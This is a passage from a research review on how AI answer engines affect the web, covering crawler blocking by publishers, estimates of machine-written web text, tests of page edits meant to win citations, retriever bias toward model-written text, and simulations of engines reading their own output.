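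The biggest sites block AI crawlers most often, which is consistent with Peyronnet's prediction about the best publishers. The count of sites therefore understates how much content becomes off limits to a crawler that follows the rules. In one panel of American households, the 30 sites received 69% of all visits to the top 500. But robots.txt files name crawlers one at a time, and none of the 24 sites changed its rules for the main search crawlers when it blocked the AI ones, so AI Overviews could still draw on the articles. Not every crawler obeys the rules, either. Zhao and Berman cite experiments by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which compliance fell as the rules got stricter, and some AI crawlers rarely checked the file. A new rule also doesn't affect copies that companies already hold.

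Blocking crawlers may have reduced publishers' readership. In the six weeks after a site first blocked a crawler, its weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to sites that hadn't blocked one. Three sources of traffic data gave similar figures, although the estimate from the one that records only human browsing was too imprecise to rule out chance. The effect was no longer statistically detectable after about 20 weeks, and it didn't appear among sites ranked 101 to 500. The estimates cover only the period before AI Overviews arrived in May 2024.

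It is hard to see how blocking could reduce visits so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots less often mentioned publishers that blocked crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But OpenAI's main crawler collects training data, which takes months to affect a chatbot's answers. When Zhao and Berman assigned random blocking dates to the same publishers 50 times, they never got a fall as large, so the result is probably not noise. The test can't rule out some other event that led publishers to block and also reduced their visits, and only six of the 30 sites never blocked, which leaves few for comparison. The study gives publishers a reason to be wary of blocking, but the 7% fall is weak evidence about what blocking an answer engine would do today.

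### Fewer articles, more buttons

Zhao and Berman did not find that large newspaper publishers had sacked their reporters or published far more text, as cheap AI writing might have led them to do. Writing and editing jobs made up a growing share of newspapers' advertised vacancies after November 2022, but only because they fell more slowly than other vacancies. Job advertisements also don't show how many people a newspaper dismissed.

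The number of new article addresses on the news sites fell moderately, while the number of image addresses rose substantially. Zhao and Berman also counted the components of archived pages and compared the changes with those at large retail sites. Interactive elements such as buttons and forms rose by 68% relative to the retailers, and advertising and tracking components by about 50%. Elements that mark articles and sections fell by 31%, but that result is no longer significant at the 5% level after correcting for the six measures tested. Images and video grew on news sites, but not detectably faster than on retail sites.

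Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move towards formats that a language model can't easily reproduce. That is plausible for interactive features, but a redesign can add dozens of buttons to a page without changing the journalism. Publishers may simply have added advertising to earn more from each visit as visits fell. AI companies are left with about the same amount of text from these publishers or slightly less, much of it behind robots.txt rules. The content figures don't cover small sites, where visits from chatbot users fell most and owners have fewer ways to make up the income.

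## Surveys of the web: how much text is now machine-written

Many sites have filled their pages with cheap AI text, though large news publishers haven't. Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from 10% to 50%, mostly because researchers count different kinds of pages. All but one of the main surveys use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies more than two billion public pages roughly once a month. AI companies also train models on filtered versions of this archive.

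### All pages, new pages and articles

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 23.6% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The study sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. It included pages of any age that Common Crawl still finds.

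In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) put the AI-written share of English pages at only 10% in July 2026. They included pages with very little main text, which are unlikely to contain AI writing that a detector can find. In Visokay and colleagues' data, about 58% of captured pages had enough main text to count. If that holds for English pages and the rest contain no AI text, the 32.8% falls to 19%. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted pages as Pew did. Pew's 10% is still below that range, so the difference in which pages they count explains most, but not all, of the gap.

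The share of AI-written text is higher among new pages, because many older pages were written before ChatGPT existed. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples carry a publication date. Of the dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI writing. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports about 35%, for English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved in mid-2025. The study used one page per website, so a hair salon's site counts as much as a newspaper's.

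The two results agree less closely than Pew suggests when it describes them as broadly in line. Pew's 35% is an average over everything published since November 2022, including the early months when little was machine-written, while Dolezal and colleagues' 35% covers only the newest pages in mid-2025. If both are right, the share among pages published after mid-2025 is probably well above 35%.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), which covers 55,400 English articles. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of new articles were mostly machine-written, and the share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results and AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI-written articles. The study included only pages with article markup,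 code that helps search engines recognise an article. Sites that want search traffic have the most reason to add this code, so the sample may over-represent them.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites instead of pages. A site counted as machine-written if most of its informative prose came from a language model with little human input. Of the sites that first appeared in the data in the first half of 2026, 20.9% met this definition, compared with 2.0% in late 2022.

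| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites that are mostly machine-written | First half of 2026 | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
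| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page each | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly machine-written | Early 2026 | 49.9% |

A 2022 Europol report forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. The figures above are all far below that.

### Correcting for detector errors

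Binoculars, the detection software He and Govindan used, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because models tend to write predictable prose. The company Pangram instead trains its detectors on examples of human and machine text.

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of human pages it wrongly flags. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of machine-written pages it correctly flags. If p is the true machine-written share, then

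flagged share = s · p + f · (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 26% of pages, with a false positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%. The true share of machine-written pages is then (0.26 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 27%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the detector would catch about 2,455 of 2,727 machine-written pages, miss the other 272, and wrongly flag about 145 human-written ones. The missed pages and false positives nearly cancel here, but they often don't. With a sensitivity of 60%, the same 26% would imply a true share of about 41%.

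A detector's error rate on the web can be very different from its error rate on test collections. Visokay and colleagues set an open Pangram detector to flag 1% of the human text in its test collections. They ran it on web snapshots from 2019 to 2021, when language models had written almost nothing online. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, which is good evidence that people had written those pages.

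It is harder to check how much machine-written text the detectors miss, because no one has a large sample of today's web with known authors. The open Pangram detector caught 72% of machine-written English in one test collection, but only 36% of machine-written text in other languages. Text from newer models is harder to detect. He and Govindan's method caught nearly all the test sites they built in April 2025 with an AI tool from the website company Wix. In September 2026 they built 67 more with an updated version of the tool, and the method missed all of them. They therefore treat their figures as lower bounds, and suspect that missed sites explain why the share of new sites they identified as machine-written fell after peaking at 25.0% in the first half of 2025.

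Visokay and colleagues estimated the detectors' error rates and the machine-written share together, allowing for differences between languages and kinds of site, and got a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4% for the share. They assumed that the error rates changed only once, after 2021. When they assumed no change, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false positive rate change gradually and got final estimates between 9% and 22%, with the machine-written share falling towards the end. They couldn't tell from the pilot data which version was right, so the real uncertainty is much wider than the published range.

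The surveys are also less independent than they appear, since Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues all relied mainly on Pangram's detectors. Pangram gave a grant to Dolezal and colleagues and let Visokay and colleagues use its commercial detector for free, but it had no say in either study. Graphite averaged Pangram's results with those of two other companies' detectors, and all three detectors showed a similar trend.

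### A plateau and an acceleration

Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. But Visokay and colleagues find that the machine-written share of all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year between February 2023 and January 2025.

The machine-written share of the whole web can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off. Suppose new pages replace a tenth of the web each year, and half of them are machine-written. Starting from zero, the overall share would rise by 5 percentage points in the first year and 4.5 in the second, with smaller gains each year as the share approached 50%.

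So the plateau is consistent with continued growth, but not obviously with growth that nearly doubles. Part of the acceleration is a delayed effect of 2023 and 2024, when the machine-written share of new articles was still climbing. Machine text may also be spreading fastest on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as business sites, or owners may be using AI to rewrite existing pages. The pilot also raises the possibility that detectors now wrongly flag more human writing and that some of the acceleration isn't real.

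### The least-linked sites

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. The top tier contains about 900 sites, including WordPress.org, Harvard and the Internet Archive. The bottom tier contains nine-tenths of all sites, including a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021.

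The share of pages containing AI text varies even more by domain type. About 29.5% of .com pages contained it, compared with 14.6% of .org pages and around 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Differences in language, page length and PageRank explain only a small part of this gap.

He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and checked the sites in the top 20 results, which can include sites that few others link to. Of the sites with enough prose to classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and these ranked almost as high as the others. For 44% of the searches, at least one mostly machine-written site appeared in the top ten.

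### More alike and more cheerful

Dolezal and colleagues asked whether web text changed as the machine-written share grew. They compared 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 to see whether, among other things, texts were more alike, more positive and less factually accurate in months with more AI text.

The researchers measured similarity of meaning by representing each text as a vector and scoring how closely pairs of vectors matched. A score of 1 means the same meaning, and a score near 0 means the texts are unrelated. Texts tended to be more similar in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). Pairs of AI texts scored 0.070 on average, 33% higher than the 0.053 for pairs of human texts. Both scores are close to zero because two random websites rarely discuss the same subject.

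The change in tone was larger. AI texts had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for human texts, and months with more AI text tended to be more positive (a correlation of 0.56). If human writing stayed the same, an increase in AI text from zero to 35% would raise the average score from 0.34 to about 0.47.

Neither result shows that using a language model made a given author's text more cheerful or less distinctive. AI text is more common on sites that sell something, and a page advertising a plumber, for example, is likely to be upbeat and to resemble other plumbers' pages whoever writes it. Anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the growth of AI text. Comparing human and AI pages on the same subject would separate these explanations.

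Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in accuracy or stylistic diversity, although 75% of the Americans they surveyed said they were seeing more false information as AI text spread, and 83% thought individual styles were disappearing. The accuracy test could easily have missed a real decline, because fifty people each checked claims from only five websites, which comes to at most eight websites a month.

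To compare style, the researchers counted the three-letter sequences that texts shared. Texts became slightly more alike as AI text grew, but the correlation of 0.24 could be chance, since with 33 samples it would need to exceed about 0.34 to be significant. Pew found clearer changes in specific writing habits. On dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, to about 2.4 per 10,000 words.

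### When people write like models

People may now be picking up these habits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which the use of "delve", "meticulous" and other words that ChatGPT overuses rose abruptly after its release. The researchers attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing it with an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT. Speech is useful evidence because speakers usually aren't reading a chatbot's answer aloud, although some talks and podcasts are scripted.

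*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) looked only at unscripted speech and found a weaker effect. Words associated with AI became more common, but the rise in "delve" wasn't significant. Some of the words may already have been gaining popularity, in which case language models learned a trend and amplified it.

The same change is harder to interpret in writing. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), "enhance" appeared 14 times in older student reports and 122 times in newer ones. The students may have learned the word from chatbots, or chatbots may have written the sentences.

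*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by comparing computer science abstracts from 2020 with ones from 2025 that a detector classified with high confidence as human-written. The topics had changed more than the style, and any drift towards the style of language models was too small to measure. But this selection probably hides some of the drift. Abstracts by people who had started to write like ChatGPT would be less likely to pass the detector, so the remaining ones would look more traditional than human writing in general.

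Visokay and colleagues' estimate has a related weakness, because they measured false positives mainly on text written before 2022. If people have since adopted the habits of language models, detectors will wrongly flag more of their writing. The pilot allowed for this kind of gradual change, which is hard to distinguish from a real increase in machine text.

Switching to a list of telltale words wouldn't solve the problem, since the words go in and out of fashion. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that "delve" peaked in scientific papers in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, as models changed and people learned to recognise it.

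Many pages are also written partly by a person and partly by a model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays revised by people with versions edited by language models. The models replaced far more of the original words than people did, and one model changed the mix of words nearly three times as much. A detector may therefore classify a person's heavily edited draft as machine-written even if every idea in it is the author's. In one test of texts that people and models had written together, the open Pangram detector flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%. Visokay and colleagues' 23.6% includes an unknown number of these mixed pages, so it doesn't measure how much of the web is written without people.

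### Why prevalence does not show motive

The machine-written share of the web could grow for several reasons. A plumber might use a chatbot because writing is a chore, a marketer might generate thousands of pages to attract search traffic, and a publisher struggling with lost visits might replace its writers to save money. A detector might give the same result for all of these pages.

He and Govindan found more direct evidence of motive by looking at how sites make money. About 80% of machine-written sites had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, compared with 60% of other sites. Many belonged to small businesses, such as plumbers and clinics. Machine-written sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters, which suggests that their owners aim to profit from one-off visits rather than build a regular readership.

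One group of 18 machine-written sites shared an advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts, with each site covering a narrow subject such as eggs. Another group of 32 had no advertising and linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to improve their search rankings. Both groups appear to be doing a kind of search marketing that existed long before AI answers and that language models have made cheaper.

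The timing also suggests that lost visits didn't start the rise. The machine-written share measured by Graphite was already about 70% of the way to its plateau by late 2023, before AI Overviews launched and while few people used chatbots regularly. Lost visits could have contributed to the faster growth since January 2025, but AI writing tools also improved during that time.

Graphite suggests that the plateau occurred because marketers learned that AI-written articles do poorly in search. It cites another of its own studies as evidence, and it has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells advice on search. The plateau could also mean that most authors willing to use AI had already started.

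Some established sites changed how they publish. He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites and found a clear shift towards machine-like text on 14% of them. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% showed such a shift. In a separate sample of older sites from Bing's results, the typical machine-written site added 2.3 times as many archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, while the typical other site added 0.7 times as many. The study didn't measure the sites' traffic, so it can't show whether owners were trying to make up for lost readers or taking advantage of cheaper writing.

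The measured share of AI-written text could also rise without any new AI text if human-written sites close or block crawlers because they lose visits. Axios notes that some paywalled sites already block Common Crawl, and their pages are presumably mostly human-written.

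## Laboratory tests of which texts answer engines pick

The owner of a kettle-care site who wants more citations could add statistics, quote an expert, or have a chatbot rewrite the whole page. The best-known early test of such changes found that simple edits helped a lot, but a larger test found that most of them did almost nothing.

### Nine edits to a page

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). They built a simple answer engine that took the top five Google results for a question and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write an answer citing them. For each of 1,000 test questions, they chose one of the five pages at random and had a language model edit it in nine ways, one at a time.

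They measured a page's visibility by counting the words in the sentences that cited it, giving later sentences less weight:

visibility = sum of (words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / total words in the answer

The sum covers only sentences that cite the page, and if a sentence cites several pages, its words are divided equally among them. The last sentence of an answer counts about 37% as much as an equally long one at the start. Aggarwal and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the pages' shares added up to 100%.

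| Edit | Share of visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

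On Perplexity, a live product, adding quotations raised visibility by about a fifth and adding statistics raised it by 9%.

Pages could make these gains without becoming more informative. In one published example, an edit to a page about robots and jobs added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement", a figure that was not in the original passage. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

### A larger test with smaller gains

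*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits, and two new ones, on about 16,000 documents covering retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. It measured how many places earlier a model cited a page after the edit.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, only three combinations of edit and subject brought a statistically significant improvement, all for retail products or video games. The largest came from putting a summary at the top of retail descriptions, which moved them up 0.36 places on average, though 61% of them did not move and 13% moved down. Adding quotations, the best edit in the earlier study, had almost no effect on most subjects. Adding statistics moved pages down by about half a place on web questions and 0.8 places on debates. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit brought a statistically significant improvement,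 and every edit moved retail products down on average.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures, because a page can take up more of an answer without the model citing it any earlier. That is plausible. They also argue that Aggarwal and colleagues' own scores fall when position is taken into account, but this is weak support because the score for added quotations falls only from 27.8% to 27.2%, still far above the 19.3% for unedited pages. The two studies also used different models and documents, which may explain part of the disagreement.

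Moving an unedited page to the top of the material given to GPT-4o-mini had a much larger effect than any edit, between 0.70 and 2.77 places depending on the subject. In *CHASE*'s tests, a randomly chosen cited document also outranked a randomly chosen uncited one about 85% of the time. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search optimization works better than editing pages to appeal to the model. But they compared edits that a site owner can easily make with a top position that the owner can't simply choose, and they didn't test what it takes to reach that position.

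### When every page has the same edit

Suppose five equally good web pages about kettles share the citations in an answer, and an edit makes a page 1.5 times as attractive to the engine. Each page's share of the citations is its attractiveness divided by the total for all five.

| Pages edited | Share of each edited page | Share of each unedited page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
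| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | |

Each owner does better by editing, however many rivals have already edited. The last of the five to edit raises its share from 14.3% to 20.0%. But once all five have edited, each has only the share it started with, despite the work of editing. Puerto and colleagues saw this pattern when they let up to ten competitors adopt the same edit. Early adopters gained the most, and the average gain shrank towards zero as the others adopted it.

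Editing can still shift visibility between pages of different rank. When Aggarwal and colleagues added source citations to all five pages at once, the visibility of the page ranked fifth by Google rose by 115%, while that of the top page fell by 30%. They suggest that such edits could help small sites compete with large companies. The percentages overstate the shift because they start from different bases. If the top page fell from 40% to 28% of an answer and the fifth rose from 8% to 17%, the top page would lose 12 percentage points and the fifth would gain 9. A page ranked fifth by Google also already outranks nearly every other page on its subject, so it may not belong to a small site.

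### Human passages against machine rewrites

The programs that find pages for the model are often neural retrievers, which turn the question and each passage into vectors and rank the passages by how well the vectors match. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these programs rank human and machine text equally. The researchers took 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages, had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite each one, and mixed the rewrites with the originals. Since a rewrite should have the same meaning as its original, an unbiased retriever should rank each first about equally often.

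The neural retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher, a tendency Dai, Zhou and colleagues named source bias. Programs that re-rank the results of a first search showed an even stronger bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the main result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. On the scientific abstracts, a retriever called TAS-B put a relevant original first for 20.0% of queries and a relevant rewrite first for 31.7%.

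The rewrites weren't easier to find in general. TAS-B put a relevant passage first for 50.7% of queries when it searched only rewrites, and for 52.7% when it searched only originals. We would expect this if the retriever scores passages higher for their style, because that advantage cancels out when every passage has it. Older programs that match keywords don't consistently favour either kind of text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

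### Disputed causes of source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues suggested that rewrites contain less stray detail and are more predictable, which makes them easier for a neural retriever to process. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a language model gives each next word a high probability. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation, arguing that retrievers overrate passages with low perplexity.

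Xion and Nejdl found that the bias depends on how developers train the retriever. They tested the retriever Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. Before this training, Contriever put relevant originals first more often than rewrites, by 27.7% to 22.7% on the scientific abstracts. Afterwards, it put the rewrites first more often, by 31.0% to 24.0%.

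Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern more widely in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance labels favoured machine text in every collection, while the other eight gave mixed results. The researchers explain that passages people marked as relevant also tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, so a retriever can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance and favour machine text, which is also fluent.

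Training can also weaken the bias. On a few collections, Contriever already strongly preferred machine text, and training brought it closer to neutral. In the published results, training seems to move retrievers towards a modest preference for machine text, whether their initial preference was stronger or weaker.

Fluency is probably only part of the shortcut. In Huang and colleagues' data, perplexity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in retrieval scores. An effect that small could still decide between two passages with the same meaning, but Xion and Nejdl also found little support for the fluency explanation. When they measured perplexity with the retriever's own internal representations, it agreed with relevance hardly more often than chance. Whatever the cause of the bias, Huang and colleagues reduced it both by choosing training examples more carefully and by removing part of the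 vectors afterwards.

Apparent source bias can also come from better content. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, machine-written pages made up half of a collection but between 68% and 76% of the top ten results. Each combined material from several original pages, and they were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%), which is a good reason to rank them higher.

### Models as shoppers

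For *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, had five language models write their own versions, and asked the same models to recommend one item from each pair. The models wrote their product descriptions from a list of facts taken from the human version, so the two versions should have differed mainly in prose.

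| Descriptions by GPT-4 | Models chose them | People chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts to the human-written ones, so the models may have preferred them partly because they were better written. That doesn't explain the models' preference for the products, where people usually chose the human-written version. But only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the figures for people's preferences are rough.

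The order of the products also affected the models' choices. Llama 3.1 picked the first product 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this bias didn't favour human or machine text overall, but it pulled the results towards 50%. The models' preference for machine text may therefore be stronger than the table shows.

For factual questions, the preference depends more on the model and on what it has to judge. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to rate human passages and machine rewrites. When asked to rate quality, both models gave the rewrites higher scores. When asked to rate how well a passage answered a particular question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference, but Llama 2 still did, and its preference grew on one of the two question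 sets. The paper's title therefore overstates the result of this rating test. Still, a page that answers a factual question probably gains less from sounding like a chatbot than a product description does.

### Their own text, or any model's text?

If each model preferred its own writing, an author would have to choose which engine to write for. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) gave some reason to expect such a preference. The models it tested could recognise their own text more often than chance, and they favoured it more after the researchers trained them to recognise it better.

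In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) checked Laurito and colleagues' data for the same effect. The analysis allowed for the fact that some models write descriptions that all models tend to choose, and that some models choose machine text more often than others do. It found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be chance. A five-point premium would almost certainly have shown up in the data. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question, as he runs a company that measures how AI engines describe brands, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

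Żatuchin also reviews later studies of self-preference, including one from 2026 in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other. The preferences of live products may overlap. By Żatuchin's account, *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared about four-fifths of their preferences about web content. If so, a site owner could suit several engines with one style, which gives authors more reason to converge on it than if each engine preferred a different one.

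### Clarity, style and agreement

Clearer writing helps human readers as well as machines. The evidence that answer engines favor it is mixed. Aggarwal and colleagues found that better fluency raised visibility by 28%, but Puerto and colleagues found no significant effect. Even if every author wrote more clearly to get picked, a page recommending vinegar would still disagree with one recommending citric acid.

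Writers can imitate a model's style without changing the facts, as in the tests by Dai, Zhou and colleagues. The laboratory evidence for an incentive to do this is stronger, at least for certain retrievers and for shopping choices. If everyone responded to that incentive, pages would sound alike but wouldn't necessarily give the same advice.

Rewarding publishers for writing what a model already says could narrow the advice itself. Publishers in Dekel and colleagues' citation game gain by moving towards the model's own answer, but there is much less evidence about whether real engines reward this. Żatuchin re-analysed a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one that a model had written. The models relied more on passages they had written themselves. Such a passage also repeats the answer the model would already give,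 so the experiment can't show whether the model relied on it more because of its style or its content.

Chen, Jin and colleagues came closer to separating them by swapping the correct answer in some passages for a false one. GPT-3.5 rated accurate human passages above its own false ones, while Llama 2 did the reverse on one set of questions. The researchers also report that models could often rely on the accurate passage even when they couldn't answer correctly without it, perhaps because a swapped answer fits badly with the text around it. A harder test would use two pages, written in the same style and each internally consistent, that give different answers, with only one matching the answer the model gives without them.

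### From fixed documents to live engines

*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most experiments on generative engine optimization keep the set of retrieved documents fixed. This isolates the effect of an edit on the answer, but on the live web the same edit can also change whether the engine retrieves the page. Suppose an engine retrieves a page for 10 of every 100 related searches, and an edit raises the page's share of each answer by 40%. If the edit also makes the page a worse match, so that the engine retrieves it for only 7 of those searches, the page's total visibility falls by 2%. Query fan-out makes the effect on retrieval harder to predict, because the page's author doesn't know what searches the model will write.

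The experiments also leave out much of what a live engine can use. Aggarwal and colleagues gave their model the cleaned text of each page, and Puerto and colleagues did the same for web questions, so links from other sites couldn't affect the choice once the engine had its documents. The models tested, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and GPT-4o-mini, are several generations behind current products, and a company can change its retriever or its instructions to the model at any time. Gains measured in 2023 or 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the size of gains today, though the arithmetic of shared citations still applies.

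Search results from a live engine give a rough check on source bias. In He and Govindan's Bing searches, mostly machine-written sites ranked no higher than other sites. Bing's ranking could still favor machine-written text, with the effect offset by such sites' tendency to have fewer links.

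## Simulations of answer engines that read their own output

Researchers use simulations to study what happens when people publish an engine's answers and the engine retrieves them later. They add machine-written pages to a small collection, ask the same questions again, and repeat. The language models normally stay fixed, so any change in the answers comes from the pages. Repeating the process can show whether a small preference for machine-written text fades after a few rounds or pushes out every other source, which a single choice between two texts can't show.

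### Filling the top ten

For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim of the South Korean search company Naver gathered ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions from the MS MARCO collection. They prompted GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write 20 articles per question as a search-marketing specialist, combining several of the original pages in each article. They added one article per question each round, so after 20 rounds, 20 of the 30 pages for each question (67%) were machine-written.

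A second version of the simulation used deliberately false pages. A model wrote a clickbait draft, then replaced the draft's names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. In both versions, either a keyword-matching program or a language model picked the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano based its answers on them.

| Pages added | Ranker | Added pages' share of top ten | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
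| None | Keyword | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | Language model | 0% | 68.4% |
| Articles combining real pages | Keyword | 81% | 67.7% |
| Articles combining real pages | Language model | 80% | 70.2% |
| Deliberately false pages | Keyword | 19% | 65.6% |
| Deliberately false pages | Language model | 0.1% | 67.9% |

Random ranking would have filled about 67% of the top ten with machine-written articles. Some of the extra places were justified because these articles were more often correct. Among pages with the right answer, a random selection would be about 72% machine-written. The remaining gap may come from the search keywords that the researchers had the model work into its articles.

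Yu, Kim and Kim use the term "retrieval collapse" for a two-stage process in which machine-written pages first take over the results, and low-quality or malicious ones then get in. They call the first stage "deceptively healthy" because the answers stay accurate while the sources become less diverse. But their only evidence of lost diversity is the share of results that were machine-written. They didn't measure whether the pages agreed, and eight articles that combine different originals could still give a range of advice. The articles also drew only on the original pages, not on earlier articles, so the simulation shows machine text displacing its sources but includes no feedback.

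The false pages did much worse, but this is weak evidence that a language model would keep out a false page written as carefully as the helpful articles. A keyword program, which doesn't assess whether claims are true, also gave the false pages far fewer places than their 67% share of the collection. They must have matched the wording of the questions poorly, probably because the researchers wrote them without using the original pages, and the language model may have rejected them for the same reason. The pages also weren't reliably false, since a judging model found the right answer in 38% of them.

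### Mistakes that become harder to check

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, answer 800 factual questions in repeated rounds. The models first answered without documents, and the researchers added those answers to a collection of human-written text. In later rounds, the models answered from documents retrieved from that collection, and the researchers added the new answers to it.

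After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. If every round added five machine-written texts per question, as the first did, there would be 50 by the end, enough to fill all the places, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds.

At first, the new text usually made it easier to find a right answer. Then the share of questions with a right answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first and tenth rounds, on the two question sets for which Chen, He and colleagues give figures, but the models' own answers stayed about as accurate as before.

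Suppose the models answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the right answer appears in the top results for 15 of the other 40. A reader who checks the sources could find the right answer to 75 questions. If the models' mistakes push those 15 right answers out of the results, the models' accuracy stays at 60%, but the number of questions the reader can answer correctly falls by 20%, from 75 to 60.

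This is close to what the researchers saw. By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the right answer for questions the models got right, and almost never for questions they got wrong. The answers had also nearly stopped changing, with fewer than 1% of questions switching between right and wrong in a round. A company that monitored only the average accuracy of its answers would miss the problem, and a user who checked the sources of a wrong answer would find them in agreement.

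### From ten answers to one

Many questions have no single right answer, so a narrower range of answers can be a loss even if nothing false is added. *RAG Collapse*, by Druck and Smith of Graphite, tests such questions. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from fetched documents.

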